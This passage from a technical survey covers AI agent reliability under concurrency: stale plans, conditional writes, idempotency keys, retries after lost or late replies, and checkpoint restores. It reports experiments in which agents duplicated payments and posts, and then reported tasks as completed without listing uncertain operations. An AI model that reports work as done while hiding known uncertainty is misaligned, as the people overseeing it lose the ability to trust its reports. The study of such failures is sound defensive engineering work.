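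The contrast between the two results is still plausible, because fusion can only help with pairs that the monitor finds, and the monitor misses most pairs. Fusion also prevents the model from evaluating the first result. Software can book the first free hour without the model, but it can't easily decide whether a meeting is important enough to move.

### Writes with a condition

All these methods check first and act afterwards, so there is always some gap between the two. Databases can remove it by making the check part of the write, and the web has a similar mechanism. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) describes how a program can attach a condition to a request that replaces or deletes something. The server tests the condition before carrying out the request. This prevents a "lost update", in which one program unknowingly overwrites another's change.

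Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of an agent that promotes a snapshot of some data to be the official version. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed its validation tests and that its record is at version 17. While the model is thinking, a new test fails, and the record moves to version 18. In simplified form, the agent's write is:

```
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
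WHERE id = 'march' AND version = 17
```

The database finds no matching record, so it changes nothing and reports that it updated zero rows. If the record had still been at version 17, the write would have succeeded. The database compares the version and makes the change as one operation, so no other program can alter the record in between.

The version number also rises when someone adds a harmless audit note, and the database then refuses a promotion that would have been safe. The agent can avoid this by stating the facts that matter instead of the version number, such as `validation = 'passed' AND promoted = false`. Zheng and colleagues compared these methods on 16 kinds of operation in a real database, with another program making a change at the worst possible moment. The table shows the results as percentages.

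| Method | Unsafe writes, all trials | Safe writes blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5 | 0 |
| Check, then write separately | 45.5 | 0 |
| Write only if the version is unchanged | 0 | 80 |
| Write only if the stated facts hold | 0 | 0 |

A separate check was useless in this test because the change always came just after it, but it worked well when changes came at random times. In one setting with 16 other programs making changes, 66 per cent of unchecked writes were unsafe, whereas the separate check never let through more than 0.2 per cent in any setting. A web agent that can't attach a condition to its request therefore still gains a lot from looking again just before it acts, unless someone can time a change to fall between the check and the action.

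Stating the facts works only if somebody lists every fact that matters, though it looks like the best method in the table. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers that their conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, and the conditions caught none of them. The version check stopped three because they changed the same record, but missed the other two, which involved changes elsewhere in the database. For an action that is hard to undo, catching dangers that nobody listed is probably worth a few needless refusals.

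The version number must come from the software's log of what it read, not from the model. Zheng and colleagues also let the models fill in the number. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7 per cent of its proposals. If it wrote 18 instead of 17 and the record had just changed to version 18, the database accepted a write based on the old facts. Across three models, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe writes in this way, compared with none when the number came from the log.

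Numbering snapshots of a web page prevents outdated actions only if every relevant change to the page raises the number. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents on several devices, numbers the agent's snapshots and rejects actions based on an old one. In a very small test, it rejected both such actions. But when the page changed and the agent took no new snapshot, the old number still counted as the latest, and the system allowed both outdated actions.

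After a refusal, a vague error message can lead the agent to try the same thing again. Zheng and colleagues tested this with small open models in cases where no retry was safe. When the message reported only that the version had changed and showed a copy of the data that could be out of date, the models retried 48.2 per cent of the time. When it showed the true current state instead, the rate was 26.6 per cent. When it also named the failed condition and the value the database had found, the rate was 1.6 per cent. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that edit shared files. A rejected edit comes back with the file's current content and a list of changes, so the agent can plan again without rereading everything.

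A refusal also wastes the reasoning that led to the action, which is a much bigger loss for a language model than for an ordinary program. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) therefore recommends locking the data before the agent reads it when wasting the reasoning would be worse than making other agents miss their turn. Locking can work between agents in one system, but an agent can't lock an airline's ticket prices while it thinks.

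### Current facts and an old plan

An agent can check that every fact is current and still act on an outdated decision. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes an agent that writes a plan to ship an order, based on version 3 of the customer's requirements. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4, but nobody replaces the plan. A second agent loads the latest plan and the latest requirements, follows the plan and ships the order, even though the plan depends on a requirement that no longer applies.

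For each input, Chen and colleagues compare three versions: *F*, which the plan used; *C*, which the acting agent holds; and *H*, which the input's owner has now. In the example, *F* is 3, and *C* and *H* are both 4. An ordinary freshness check compares *C* with *H* and finds nothing wrong. The researchers' software, PlanFence, also compares *F* with *H*. The application stores links from each plan to the exact inputs it used, and before an important action, PlanFence uses these links to get the current versions from the owners. If something has changed, it fetches the new version if necessary and lets the agent replan once. If the new plan is also out of date, or a link is missing, PlanFence blocks the action.

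The problem arose without being staged in 30 trial workflows that lacked such a check. Only three of the acting agents held an outdated requirement, but 28 of the plans were based on one. In 15 runs, the agent had the new requirement in memory but still carried out the wrong action from the old plan.

Chen and colleagues then ran 30 workflows with five agents each and changed one requirement after planning. The agents acted on the old plan in all 30 workflows when they had only a freshness check, and completed all 30 correctly with PlanFence. The freshness check was unlikely to help because it updated the agent's memory only after the agent had chosen its action. In a fairer variant that updated the memory first, the agent chose correctly in 28 of 30 runs. None of the workflows succeeded, however, because another agent that still had the old requirement undid the work.

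A central store that kept the same links also scored 30 out of 30, so the links matter more than PlanFence's particular design. A test with *S-Bus* (2026), software that logs which versions each agent session has read, supports this. S-Bus caught all 30 changes when the same session planned and acted. When a different session inherited the plan, it caught none, because its log for that session didn't include the versions the planner had read. Once the researchers supplied those versions, it caught all 30 again.

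When inputs change rarely, simple synchronisation delays actions less than PlanFence does. It announces every change to every agent and compares the plan's inputs with the announced versions. Over a simulated mobile network, it delayed each action by 52 milliseconds when there was one change for every four actions, and by 1,196 milliseconds when there were 16 changes per action. PlanFence's delay stayed between 143 and 237 milliseconds. Synchronisation was as fast or faster up to about one change per action, and PlanFence was faster at four or more. PlanFence also saves less when an action depends on most of the shared data, because it then has to check nearly all of it.

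Neither PlanFence nor the central store helps if the inputs change faster than the agent can plan. With two relevant changes a second and a two-second planning delay, both blocked all 30 trials. PlanFence also leaves a short gap between the owners' replies and the action, and in one live run an input changed during that gap. Closing the gap would require the shipping system itself to refuse any order based on version 3 once the customer's requirements had changed to version 4.

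## Retrying an action that may already have happened

A service can refuse a request that depends on outdated facts, as the database did in the previous section, but the agent still relies on a reply to learn whether its request took effect. Suppose the bill-paying agent sends the bank an order to pay invoice 17 and hears nothing for 30 seconds. The agent sees the same timeout whether the order never reached the bank or the bank paid the invoice and its confirmation got lost.

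Sending the order again may make the firm pay twice, but not sending it may leave the supplier unpaid. If the agent asks the bank for confirmation, that reply can get lost too. Engineers of distributed systems have dealt with this problem for decades, mostly by designing requests that are safe to repeat.

### Idempotent operations and idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. "Mark invoice 17 as approved" is idempotent, but "pay the supplier $500" is not. "Carry out payment order 8341 for $500, unless you have already done so" is idempotent too. The bank can recognize a repeat because the order has a unique number and the bank keeps a record of the orders it has handled.

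An idempotency key gives a request that kind of identity. The payment company Stripe accepts one with every request that creates or updates something. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a payment in the original version of its interface works like this:

1. The sender makes up a unique key, such as a long random string, and includes it in a request to charge $500.
2. Stripe starts to process the charge and saves its response under that key.
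3. If the response doesn't arrive, the sender repeats the request with the same key.
4. Stripe finds the key and returns the saved response without charging the customer again. If the repeated request has a different amount, Stripe returns an error.

Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and it then treats a request that reuses the key as new. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore tells senders to stop retrying after 24 hours, with either the old key or a new one, and to look up what happened. If they can't find out, they should contact Stripe before repeating the payment. If the saved response is a server error, the sender can't tell from it whether the charge went through, and repeating the request returns the same error. In the newer version of the interface, Stripe responds to a repeated request by trying to finish the failed work.

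A version check like the one in the previous section can sometimes replace a key, because the first copy of a request to arrive changes the version and the database then rejects the second. This doesn't work for a new payment or email, which has no earlier version to check.

### Testing agents with lost and late replies

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle missing replies in a simulated workplace called LIMBO. It has six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In one task, the agent announces a software release on two social platforms, opens a ticket and emails the team. Every task ends with an instruction to do each action exactly once.

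In most runs, or episodes, the software attaches a fault to one of the agent's writes. There are twelve kinds of fault. These four matter most here:

| Fault | What the agent sees | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lost request | A timeout | Nothing |
| Lost acknowledgement | A timeout | The service carried out the request at once |
| Late commit | A timeout | The request takes effect later, in most tests 90 seconds after the agent sent it |
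| Redelivery | Success | The network delivered the request twice, and the service carried out both copies |

The other faults include server errors on requests that may have succeeded, batches that stop halfway, and ordinary outages. After a fault, the agent can check the service, wait, or ask a simulated on-call operator for help. Its final report gives a status and lists any operations it is unsure about. A program then counts the actual effects in a ledger the agent can't see. Charging a customer twice counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds one charge.

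Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, using a minimal harness and three production ones (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). The table shows how often, in per cent, models duplicated the write when each fault occurred. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the test.

| Models | Lost acknowledgement | Server error hiding a success | Late commit | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
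| Six frontier models | 0.5 | 8 | 56 | 74 |
| Two weaker models | 18 | 47 | 70–71 | 75 |

The frontier models almost always handled a lost acknowledgement correctly, because they checked the service before resending the request. Agents also completed the task in 99 per cent of episodes where the request had not been carried out at all, so the models were not avoiding duplicates by leaving work undone.

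The same careful behaviour failed when an action took effect late. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 posted the announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the latest posts, sent the announcement again, and listed the posts once more. It then opened the ticket, emailed the team and reported the task as completed. The first post took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, so the announcement appeared twice.

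Duplicate rates on late commits varied widely between models, from 25 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 72 per cent for Grok 4.7. On redelivery, all eight models created duplicates in 74 or 75 per cent of cases. The agent gets no sign that anything is wrong, so even a better model has no information it could use to avoid the duplicate. The redelivery rate mainly reflects how many of the writes in LIMBO are unsafe to repeat, and it would change with a different selection of services. These rates don't measure how often agents create duplicates in ordinary work, because Li caused the faults deliberately and didn't estimate how common they are in real services.

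The choice of harness made little difference, with duplicate rates between 26 and 30 per cent across the four harnesses when they ran the same models. But Li also tested automatic retries, a common feature of client software, which happen before the model sees an error. They reduced the share of episodes in which the agent did everything exactly once from 72 to 50 per cent, because every lost acknowledgement became a duplicate before the model could check.

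### Why checking is not enough

The late-commit problem would remain even with a perfect model. Suppose that either the network has lost the order for invoice 17 or the order is stuck in a queue at the bank. In this example, the bank's ledger is always up to date, and the bank does not accept keys.

| Time | If the order is lost | If the order is late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent sends the order | The agent sends the order |
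| 30 s | The agent stops waiting | The agent stops waiting |
| 40 s | The ledger shows no payment | The ledger shows no payment |
| 45 s | The agent sends the order again, and the bank pays | The agent sends the order again, and the bank pays |
| 90 s | Nothing happens | The bank carries out the first order and pays again |

When the agent decides at 45 seconds, it has the same information in both worlds, so any rule that makes it resend the order in the first will also make it resend the order in the second. Checking five times instead of once would give the same result, as long as the agent decides before 90 seconds.

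Li proves this for any method that bases its decisions only on what the agent observes. Let *T* be the longest the method takes after the timeout to finish the job if the original request was lost. Let *λ* be the lag of the service's reads, and *δ* the time from the timeout until the late request takes effect. If the write is neither idempotent nor protected by a key, the method will produce a duplicate whenever

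δ > T + λ

The proof has four steps:

1. If the request was lost, the agent can finish the job only by sending it again. It must therefore do so within time *T* of the timeout.
2. If the request is late, it has no effect until time *δ*, and no read can show the effect before then.
3. Since *δ* is longer than *T*, everything the agent has observed by the time it would send again is the same in both worlds. So it sends again in the second world too.
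4. The late request then takes effect as well, which makes two.

In the example, *T* is 15 seconds, *λ* is zero and *δ* is 60 seconds. A slower method would handle this delay but fail with a longer one.

The result doesn't cover an agent that is willing to leave the job unfinished. Such an agent can refuse to send again and report that it doesn't know whether the invoice is paid. The result also assumes that the agent knows no limit on how late the request can be. If the bank guarantees that it will carry out an order within two minutes or never, the agent can wait for two minutes plus the ledger's lag and then check. If the payment is still missing, the bank will never carry out the order. Alternatively, the bank could provide a status check that distinguishes a cancelled order from a queued one, and the agent could send the order again as soon as it saw that the first one was cancelled.

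### Why a key is enough

Suppose instead that the bank accepts a key with each order, carries out at most one order per key, and answers any repeat with the original result. If a batch of payments stops halfway, a repeat with the same key continues from that point. Li's second result is that the agent can then repeat the order with the same key until the bank confirms it.

All copies of the order have the same key, including the late one and any that the network delivered twice, so the bank pays at most once. The agent keeps resending the order until it gets a confirmation, so the bank pays at least once, and the agent never has to find out whether an earlier copy was already paid.

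The proof assumes that the bank keeps the key for as long as copies of the order can arrive, and that a confirmation eventually comes. Stripe's rules don't fully guarantee either, because of the 24-hour limit and the saved errors. The limit is long enough for most late requests, but an agent that resumes a payment after a weekend can't rely on the old key.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) turns the two results into a rule. A retry is justified if a valid key prevents a duplicate, or if the agent has proof that the first request ended without effect and can't take effect later. An empty search result does not establish either condition. The table shows how many payments each choice leads to when the agent has checked the ledger and found nothing.

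| Choice | Order lost | Order late | Order carried out, ledger out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send again with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't send again | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that resends a payment without a key may get the right result, but only by luck. A test that checks only the final number of payments will score it the same as an agent that used the key.

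### The price of waiting

Many services don't accept keys. In LIMBO's original design, only billing and one social platform, Mastodon, accepted them. Waiting is the obvious alternative, and Li measured how well it works with four models. When an agent tried to repeat a request whose outcome was unknown, software held the repeat until a set time plus the service's documented read lag had passed since the original request. It then checked the service and let the repeat through only if the effect was still missing.

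When every late request took 90 seconds, this worked very well if the assumed limit was long enough. With an assumed limit of 60 seconds, only 43 per cent of episodes ended with everything done exactly once. With a limit of 120 seconds, 99 per cent did, and the average episode took 3.8 simulated minutes instead of 2.9. Waiting is a good solution if a service documents a short limit and keeps to it.

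In a second test, the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, with many short ones and a long tail. The software had no advance information about the length of each delay. "Delays covered" in the table is the share of late requests that took effect within the assumed limit.

| Method | Delays covered (%) | Exactly-once success (%) | Minutes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on its own | – | 34 | 2.8 |
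| Wait 5 minutes | 50 | 67 | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | 62 | 71 | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | 82 | 84 | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write | – | 92 | 0.9 |
| Keys on every write, with a guard | – | 94 | 1.5 |

The guard in the last row is software between the agent and the services. It attaches a key if the agent has not supplied one, and checks the service before allowing a repeated request. With keys available, even agents without the guard finished faster than in the original design, probably because they could repeat a request without first investigating what had happened.

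Waiting an hour still failed in about one episode in six and took more than 30 times as long as using keys with the guard. Li also tested an imaginary program that knew when each late request would take effect and waited exactly that long. It succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes but needed 19.5 minutes on average. No method based on waiting could be much faster without being less safe, because the requests themselves took that long to take effect.

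The figures depend on the range of delays Li chose. An hour would cover every case if the delays were shorter, and fewer cases if they were longer. The comparison also measures only time. An hour's wait may be a minor drawback for a $50,000 payment, but an agent restoring a broken website can't wait that long. A later section covers when a check is worthwhile.

### Waiting from the wrong moment

Some agents chose to wait without any software forcing them to, and this often failed on services with eventual consistency. LIMBO's Sent folder, for example, can take up to two minutes to show a new email. Suppose an agent sends an email, gets a timeout after 30 seconds, waits two more minutes, and finds nothing in the folder at 150 seconds. If the email went out late, at 90 seconds, it may not appear until 210 seconds. The agent allowed for the lag but counted it from the timeout instead of from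 when the email went out, which it didn't know.

In 123 late-commit episodes, an agent waited at least a minute and then sent the request again. All 123 ended with a duplicate, and nearly all involved a service whose reads lagged. Waiting may still have helped in other episodes, because an agent that found its email after the wait had no reason to resend it and so isn't counted here. Among the 84 episodes in which the agent never resent the request, about one per cent went wrong.

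Lagging reads also caused mistakes when the original request had gone through at once. After a lost acknowledgement, agents that checked before sending again created duplicates in 13.4 per cent of cases when reads lagged and 0.8 per cent when reads were up to date. Documenting the lag in the tool descriptions helped somewhat. When Li removed that documentation, the overall duplicate rate in a matched set of episodes rose from 22 to 34 per cent. Adding a warning that a write was not idempotent made no clear difference.

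Removing the instruction to do everything exactly once raised the rate of duplicates after late commits from 58 to 71 per cent in a test with six models. On faults that a check could resolve, the rate rose from 12 to 22 per cent, mostly because the weaker models checked less. Users rarely include such an instruction, so the main results may be too favourable to weaker models.

### When the key was missing or different

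Li then changed the services so that every write accepted a key. Agents used keys in 98 per cent of the episodes with a fault, although keys were optional. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. For late commits it fell from 61 to 9 per cent, and for redelivery from 74 to 7 per cent.

The remaining duplicates after late commits came from agents that used keys inconsistently:

| How the agent repeated the request | Number of repeats | Duplicates (%) |
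|---|---|---|
| With the same key as the first attempt | 432 | 0 |
| After a first attempt without a key | 56 | 68 |
| With a new key | 2 | 100 |

If the agent adds a key only after a timeout, the key can't prevent a duplicate of the first request, because the bank has one order without a key and one with a key and no reason to treat them as the same. In the two cases with a new key, the agent had changed the original one, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end. The service treats a changed key as a separate request, even though a person might number attempts this way just to keep a tidy log.

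The guard should have prevented the second problem in the table by attaching a key to the first attempt. But late commits still led to duplicates in 7 per cent of episodes with the guard, probably because the agent retried with a different key from the guard's. Li recommends that the harness create one key for each intended action and use it in place of any key the model supplies on a repeat.

Liu and colleagues found that the way a key is labelled can also lead an agent to pick the wrong one. They told models that a request had timed out, gave them its original key, and explained exactly how keys worked. Some prompts also contained an unrelated key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in all 40 decisions when there was no second key, and in 39 of 40 when the researchers labelled the second one "Alternative key string". When they labelled it "Candidate recovery key", the model reused the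 original in only 10 of 40 decisions, chose the wrong key in 11, and left the problem unresolved in 19.

Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time, so this isn't a general weakness of current models. The label was also misleading. Still, the test shows why letting a model copy keys from a log is risky when the log may contain several.

The harness or the service can create keys without involving the model. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes an interface for business software in which every tool that changes something requires a key, which the caller computes from selected fields of the request. If the same key arrives again within 24 hours, the tool returns the earlier result. The agent can't forget a key computed this way, but someone has to choose the right fields. If the key depends on the text of an email, it will change when the agent rewords the email on its second attempt.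 If a payment's key depends only on the supplier and the amount, the bank will treat two separate $500 payments on the same day as one. For invoice 17, the invoice number and the supplier would probably be enough.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends that agents also keep a store of finished operations and look up the key there before they act. An agent that hands part of its work to another agent should pass the key on, or derive a new one from it in a fixed way. The store helps only if it contains the result. If the bank pays but the confirmation gets lost, neither the agent's store nor its notes will show the payment. A restart can also lose the key, which the next section covers.

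When a service doesn't accept keys, the agent can sometimes put an identifier in the item it creates. Teaching slides from UT Austin give the example of a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code. The agent includes a unique marker in the description, searches for that marker before each attempt, and creates the pull request only if it finds nothing. For a payment, the marker could go in the reference field. The marker keeps the agent from mistaking a similar payment for its own, but a delayed request that arrives after the search can still cause a duplicate.

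### Writes that agents could not check

One result in LIMBO seems backwards. The table shows how often frontier models saw an error and duplicated a write that the service had already carried out or would carry out later. It covers only writes that were unsafe to repeat and didn't accept an idempotency key.

| Can the agent check the write? | Duplicates (%) | What agents usually did |
|---|---|---|
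| Yes, and reads are up to date | 28 | Checked (96%) |
| Yes, but reads lag | 31 | Checked (89%) |
| No | 13 | Asked the operator (87%) |

Agents did better when they had no way to check whether a request had gone through. In most of those cases they asked a person, who could find out what had happened. When they could check, they saw no sign of a request that was still on its way and sent it again. The check returns the same empty result whether a request was lost or will commit later, so nothing prompted them to ask.

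The size of the difference is less certain than the behaviour behind it. Only one service in LIMBO, the social platform X, had no way to check, so the 13 per cent comes from one kind of post. The mix of faults also differed between the groups. The simulated operator had advantages over a real colleague, because it could see what had happened to each failed request, always told the truth, and took 15 minutes to answer. By then, a request with a 90-second delay had taken effect. A real colleague who opens the same page after 20 seconds will make the same mistake as the agent.

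Frontier models almost never duplicated a write after a lost acknowledgement because they read back the state, so removing services' read functions would not help agents. But an agent that doesn't know what a check can miss trusts it too much. Li recommends that services state how far their reads can lag and how late a request can take effect. If a service doesn't state these limits, an agent that finds nothing after a timeout should treat the outcome as unknown. If the action is irreversible and has no key, the agent should ask someone who can see the service's internal records.

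Telling an agent that software will check an action's outcome can make the agent less likely to ask its operator. Li's guard told GPT-6 Sol that it would verify the outcome before allowing an identical retry. In late-commit episodes without keys on every write, the model asked the operator in 3 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent without the guard. Its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 per cent, because the guard couldn't detect late requests either. The guard did help the weakest model in that test, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, whose exactly-once success rate across all faults rose from 59 to 76 per cent. Li suggests that such software should attach keys silently, or tell the model that an outcome is uncertain without claiming to settle it.

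Agents showed no sign of taking more care with actions they couldn't undo. After an unclear error, they repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 6.3 per cent for reversible writes. The difference could be due to chance.

### Reports of success after a duplicate

In Li's main experiment, 1,279 episodes ended with at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of them, and in 80 per cent it also listed no operation as uncertain. A manager who read such a report would have no reason to look for a second payment.

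Many of these agents could not have known about the duplicate. Judging by the duplicate rates for each fault, redelivery caused nearly half of the 1,279 cases. The service reports success after a redelivery, so an honest agent would have written the same report. Most of the other agents had seen a timeout or a server error and could have mentioned it in the final report. Even if every agent in the redelivery cases listed nothing as uncertain, at least about six in ten of the others must also have listed nothing.

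Those agents had probably concluded from the second attempt that the problem was solved. The retry returned a success message, and a check straight afterwards could show exactly one post, because the post from the first request had not arrived yet. The report was consistent with everything the agent had seen since the timeout, but it was wrong because the agent no longer considered that the first request could still take effect.

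The harness can make these reports more useful without relying on the model's judgement. It logs every request, so it can attach a list of all writes that timed out or returned a server error, with the times of any repeats. The manager would then know that the agent sent the payment for invoice 17 twice and could check the bank statement the next day. A redelivery would not appear on the list, because the log would contain one request and one success. Only a comparison with the bank's records would reveal the second payment.

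### Other experiments on retries

Three other studies from 2026 looked at the same problem, and Li describes two of them. In *Did It Happen?*, Shengyao Sun gave five models the same timeout in pairs of cases that differed in whether the request had taken effect. When the models had neither a status check nor a stable key, they resent the request without checking about half the time. LIMBO's much better result for lost acknowledgements may reflect newer models, the instruction to act exactly once, or its agents usually having some way to check. Sun did not test services whose reads lag. *IdempotencyBench*, by Sanjana Gopnal Swamy, used scripted agents, so it can't show how often models make mistakes, but it also concluded that a key helps only if it stays the same across retries.

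In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested software that checks the service before allowing a retry and attaches a key. They ran Google's Gemini Flash-Lite 300 times on two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault rate, the software cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72 to 20 per cent on the first task and from 76 to 20 per cent on the second.

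That is a large improvement over a weak baseline, since the agent without the software was instructed to retry failed calls without checking or using a key. Checking before a retry mainly helps agents that wouldn't otherwise check. When Li tested the same idea on agents that could decide for themselves, it made almost no difference to three frontier models and raised the exactly-once success of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash only from 59 to 62 per cent.

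In a separate test on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues also tried a version that checked but never retried. It produced a duplicate in 20 per cent of runs, compared with 28 per cent for the full method and 42 per cent for the agent that retried without checking. It completed slightly more tasks than the full method. The test was too small to show that retries do more harm than good, but the result fits Li's finding that each retry without reliable protection is another chance to repeat the action.

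How long an agent keeps working may also matter. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a single decision after a timeout, with an inconclusive check and no key. In all 128 trials, it left the problem unresolved and did not resend the request. In LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, the same model created duplicates after 65 per cent of late commits. The tasks and settings differed, so the gap may have other causes. But in a longer task, an agent that leaves a payment unresolved has many later steps at which it can send the payment again.

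## Restoring an agent from a checkpoint

An idempotency key prevents the agent from paying invoice 17 twice only while the agent has the key. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at 10:00, the agent pays the invoice at 10:05, and the machine crashes at 10:06. The harness then restarts the agent from the 10:00 checkpoint. The agent's notes, conversation and plan all show the invoice as unpaid, and the agent no longer has the key.

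This is harder to notice than a timeout, which at least gives the agent a reason to check. A restored agent hasn't seen an error, and according to its records it hasn't tried to pay yet.

### What a checkpoint saves

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve systems that save and restore agents, and sorts them by what each one restores.

| What the checkpoint covers | Examples | What it leaves out |
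|---|---|---|
| The conversation, progress and intermediate results | LangGraph, CrewAI | Files and running programs |
| Project files, often with part of the conversation | Cline, Hermes, Claude Code | Running programs, installed software and files elsewhere |
| A whole virtual machine, including its memory | E2B | Everything outside the machine |

A checkpoint does not cover changes outside the system, such as those at a bank, at a supplier or in someone's mailbox. Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism in these systems that ties such changes to a checkpoint. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always return to an earlier point, from the outside world, which it can restore only partly.

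A restore can also make the agent's records inconsistent with its files. Cline, a coding agent, lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. Suppose an agent repairs a file, tests it and records that the tests passed. If the user then restores only the files, the fault comes back but the record of the passing tests remains, so that record is now stale even though nobody outside has changed anything.

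Anthropic describes similar limits for Claude Code. The agent saves a checkpoint at every user prompt, and the user can later restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring the code reverses only edits that Claude made with its file-editing tools, not changes from shell commands, and it usually misses edits by subagents, other sessions or the user. It would not have recovered Gupta's files, because the agent moved them with a shell command. Anthropic recommends version control, such as Git, for permanent history.

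### Saving before sending

Researchers in distributed systems call this the output commit problem. A program that recovers by returning to an earlier state can't take back what it has sent to the outside world, just as a cash machine can't take back banknotes. Before sending anything, it must therefore save enough to guarantee that no later restore will return it to a point before the message was sent. Strom and Yemini dealt with the problem in their 1985 work on recovery, and Elnozahy and colleagues covered it in a 2002 survey.

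Databases use a related method called write-ahead logging, and Mohan and colleagues published a well-known version in 1992. The database writes a description of each change to a log on disk before making the change. After a crash, it uses the log to reapply the changes of finished transactions and reverse those of unfinished ones.

The bill-paying agent could likewise write "sending order 8341 for invoice 17" to a log before it contacts the bank. The log must be outside the checkpoint, or the restore will erase this entry. If the entry has no result when the agent restarts, the payment may or may not have gone out. If the entry includes the idempotency key, the agent can retry with that key while the bank still recognizes it.

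### Replaying a recorded history

Durable execution engines use a log to recover a whole program. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains how one such engine does this for a program that handles pizza orders:

1. The program adds up the price, looks up the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and sends a bill.
2. Temporal records each outside operation and its result in a history.
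3. The program crashes partway through.
4. Temporal has the program run again from the first line with the original input. When the program asks for the distance, it gets the recorded answer, and Temporal doesn't repeat the lookup.
5. When the program passes the last recorded event, it goes back to carrying out operations for real.

If Temporal's history contains the result of sending the bill, Temporal reuses that result and the customer isn't billed again. But if the crash came after the bill was sent and before Temporal recorded the result, a safe retry still needs an idempotency key.

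Replay works only if the program issues the same commands in the same order each time. In another of Temporal's examples, a program waits four hours before writing a report if a random number is at least 50. On the first run the number is 84, so the program waits. During the replay it is 14, so the program goes straight to the report. This doesn't match the history, which has a timer at that point, so the replay can't continue.

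A language model can give a different answer each time it is called, so Temporal tells developers to treat a model call as an outside operation, like a database query. During replay, the software then reads the model's earlier answer from the history instead of calling the model again. Agents built with LangGraph can also run this way, according to Temporal's *LangGraph integration*. The danger arises when the software restores an earlier state and lets the model make the decision again.

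### The transfer that went out twice

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show what can happen then, using a $500 transfer to someone called Bob:

1. The user asks for the transfer, and the software saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a random reference, and the bank sends the money.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt. The reply is malformed and crashes the agent.
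4. The software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer.
5. The agent sees an unfinished task, makes up a new reference and sends the order.
6. The bank finds no earlier transfer with that reference, so it sends another $500.

Bob now has $1,000. The bank's check for duplicates worked as designed, and its records show two ordinary transfers with different references.

Zheng and colleagues trace the problem to the language model. Existing protections rely on a repeated request being identical to the first, but a model writes a slightly different one after each restart. Rounding differences in the hardware can cause this even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness.

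An ordinary program would also pay twice after a restore if it generated a random payment reference after the checkpoint. The harness can prevent this by creating the reference first and saving it in the checkpoint. Keeping the rest of the request the same is harder, since the model may reword the description or split the payment in two.

The researchers tested the example on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. This is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicate payments. It doesn't show how often they happen in practice, because the researchers placed the checkpoint just before the transfer. A stronger model might check recent transfers before paying, but its restored records would give it no reason to.

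A survey of twelve agent frameworks (software for building agents) found at least 45 reports of unwanted side effects from tool calls, with some in every framework. In these reports, CrewAI sent emails again, n8n repeated charges, and Claude Code ran a tool a second time after the user had approved it. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Not all the reports involve a restore, and the number for each framework probably depends partly on how many people use it. A restore can also let an agent reuse a single-use authorisation, unless the service that accepts it keeps its own record of which ones have been used.

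### What frameworks promise on resume

LangGraph divides an agent's work into steps called nodes, which can contain smaller units called tasks. According to *Durable execution*, in LangChain's current LangGraph documentation, an interrupted run restarts at the beginning of the node where it stopped, not at the same line. LangGraph reuses the saved results of finished tasks and reruns any task that started but didn't finish. LangChain therefore advises developers to put each outside action in its own task, and to use idempotency keys or check for existing results.

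Developers also choose how often LangGraph saves. In the fastest mode, it saves only when the run ends or pauses for a person, so it can't recover from a crash in between. In the safest mode, it saves before each new step.

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how LangGraph and four other frameworks behave when they resume a run. The main tests used ordinary programs in place of a language model, so a model rewording its request could not have caused any repeated action. LangGraph 1.2.9 behaved as documented after a pause for human input. After a crash, it reran a finished task whose result it had already saved, contrary to its documentation.

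CrewAI 1.15.2 also reran completed steps, although it is documented to resume "without re-running completed work". LlamaIndex offers a weaker guarantee, under which a step that was in progress runs again from the beginning, so developers must make its effects safe to repeat. The frameworks Khan tested all behaved differently from one another, so a developer who moves a payment agent between them has to retest crash recovery.

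Khan also had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph run at the same time. In nearly every trial, each process carried out the action that was waiting for approval. For example, if two servers both receive a manager's approval of invoice 17, each may pay it. The agent's model does not cause this error, so a better model would not prevent it.

### Replaying a result or starting a new branch

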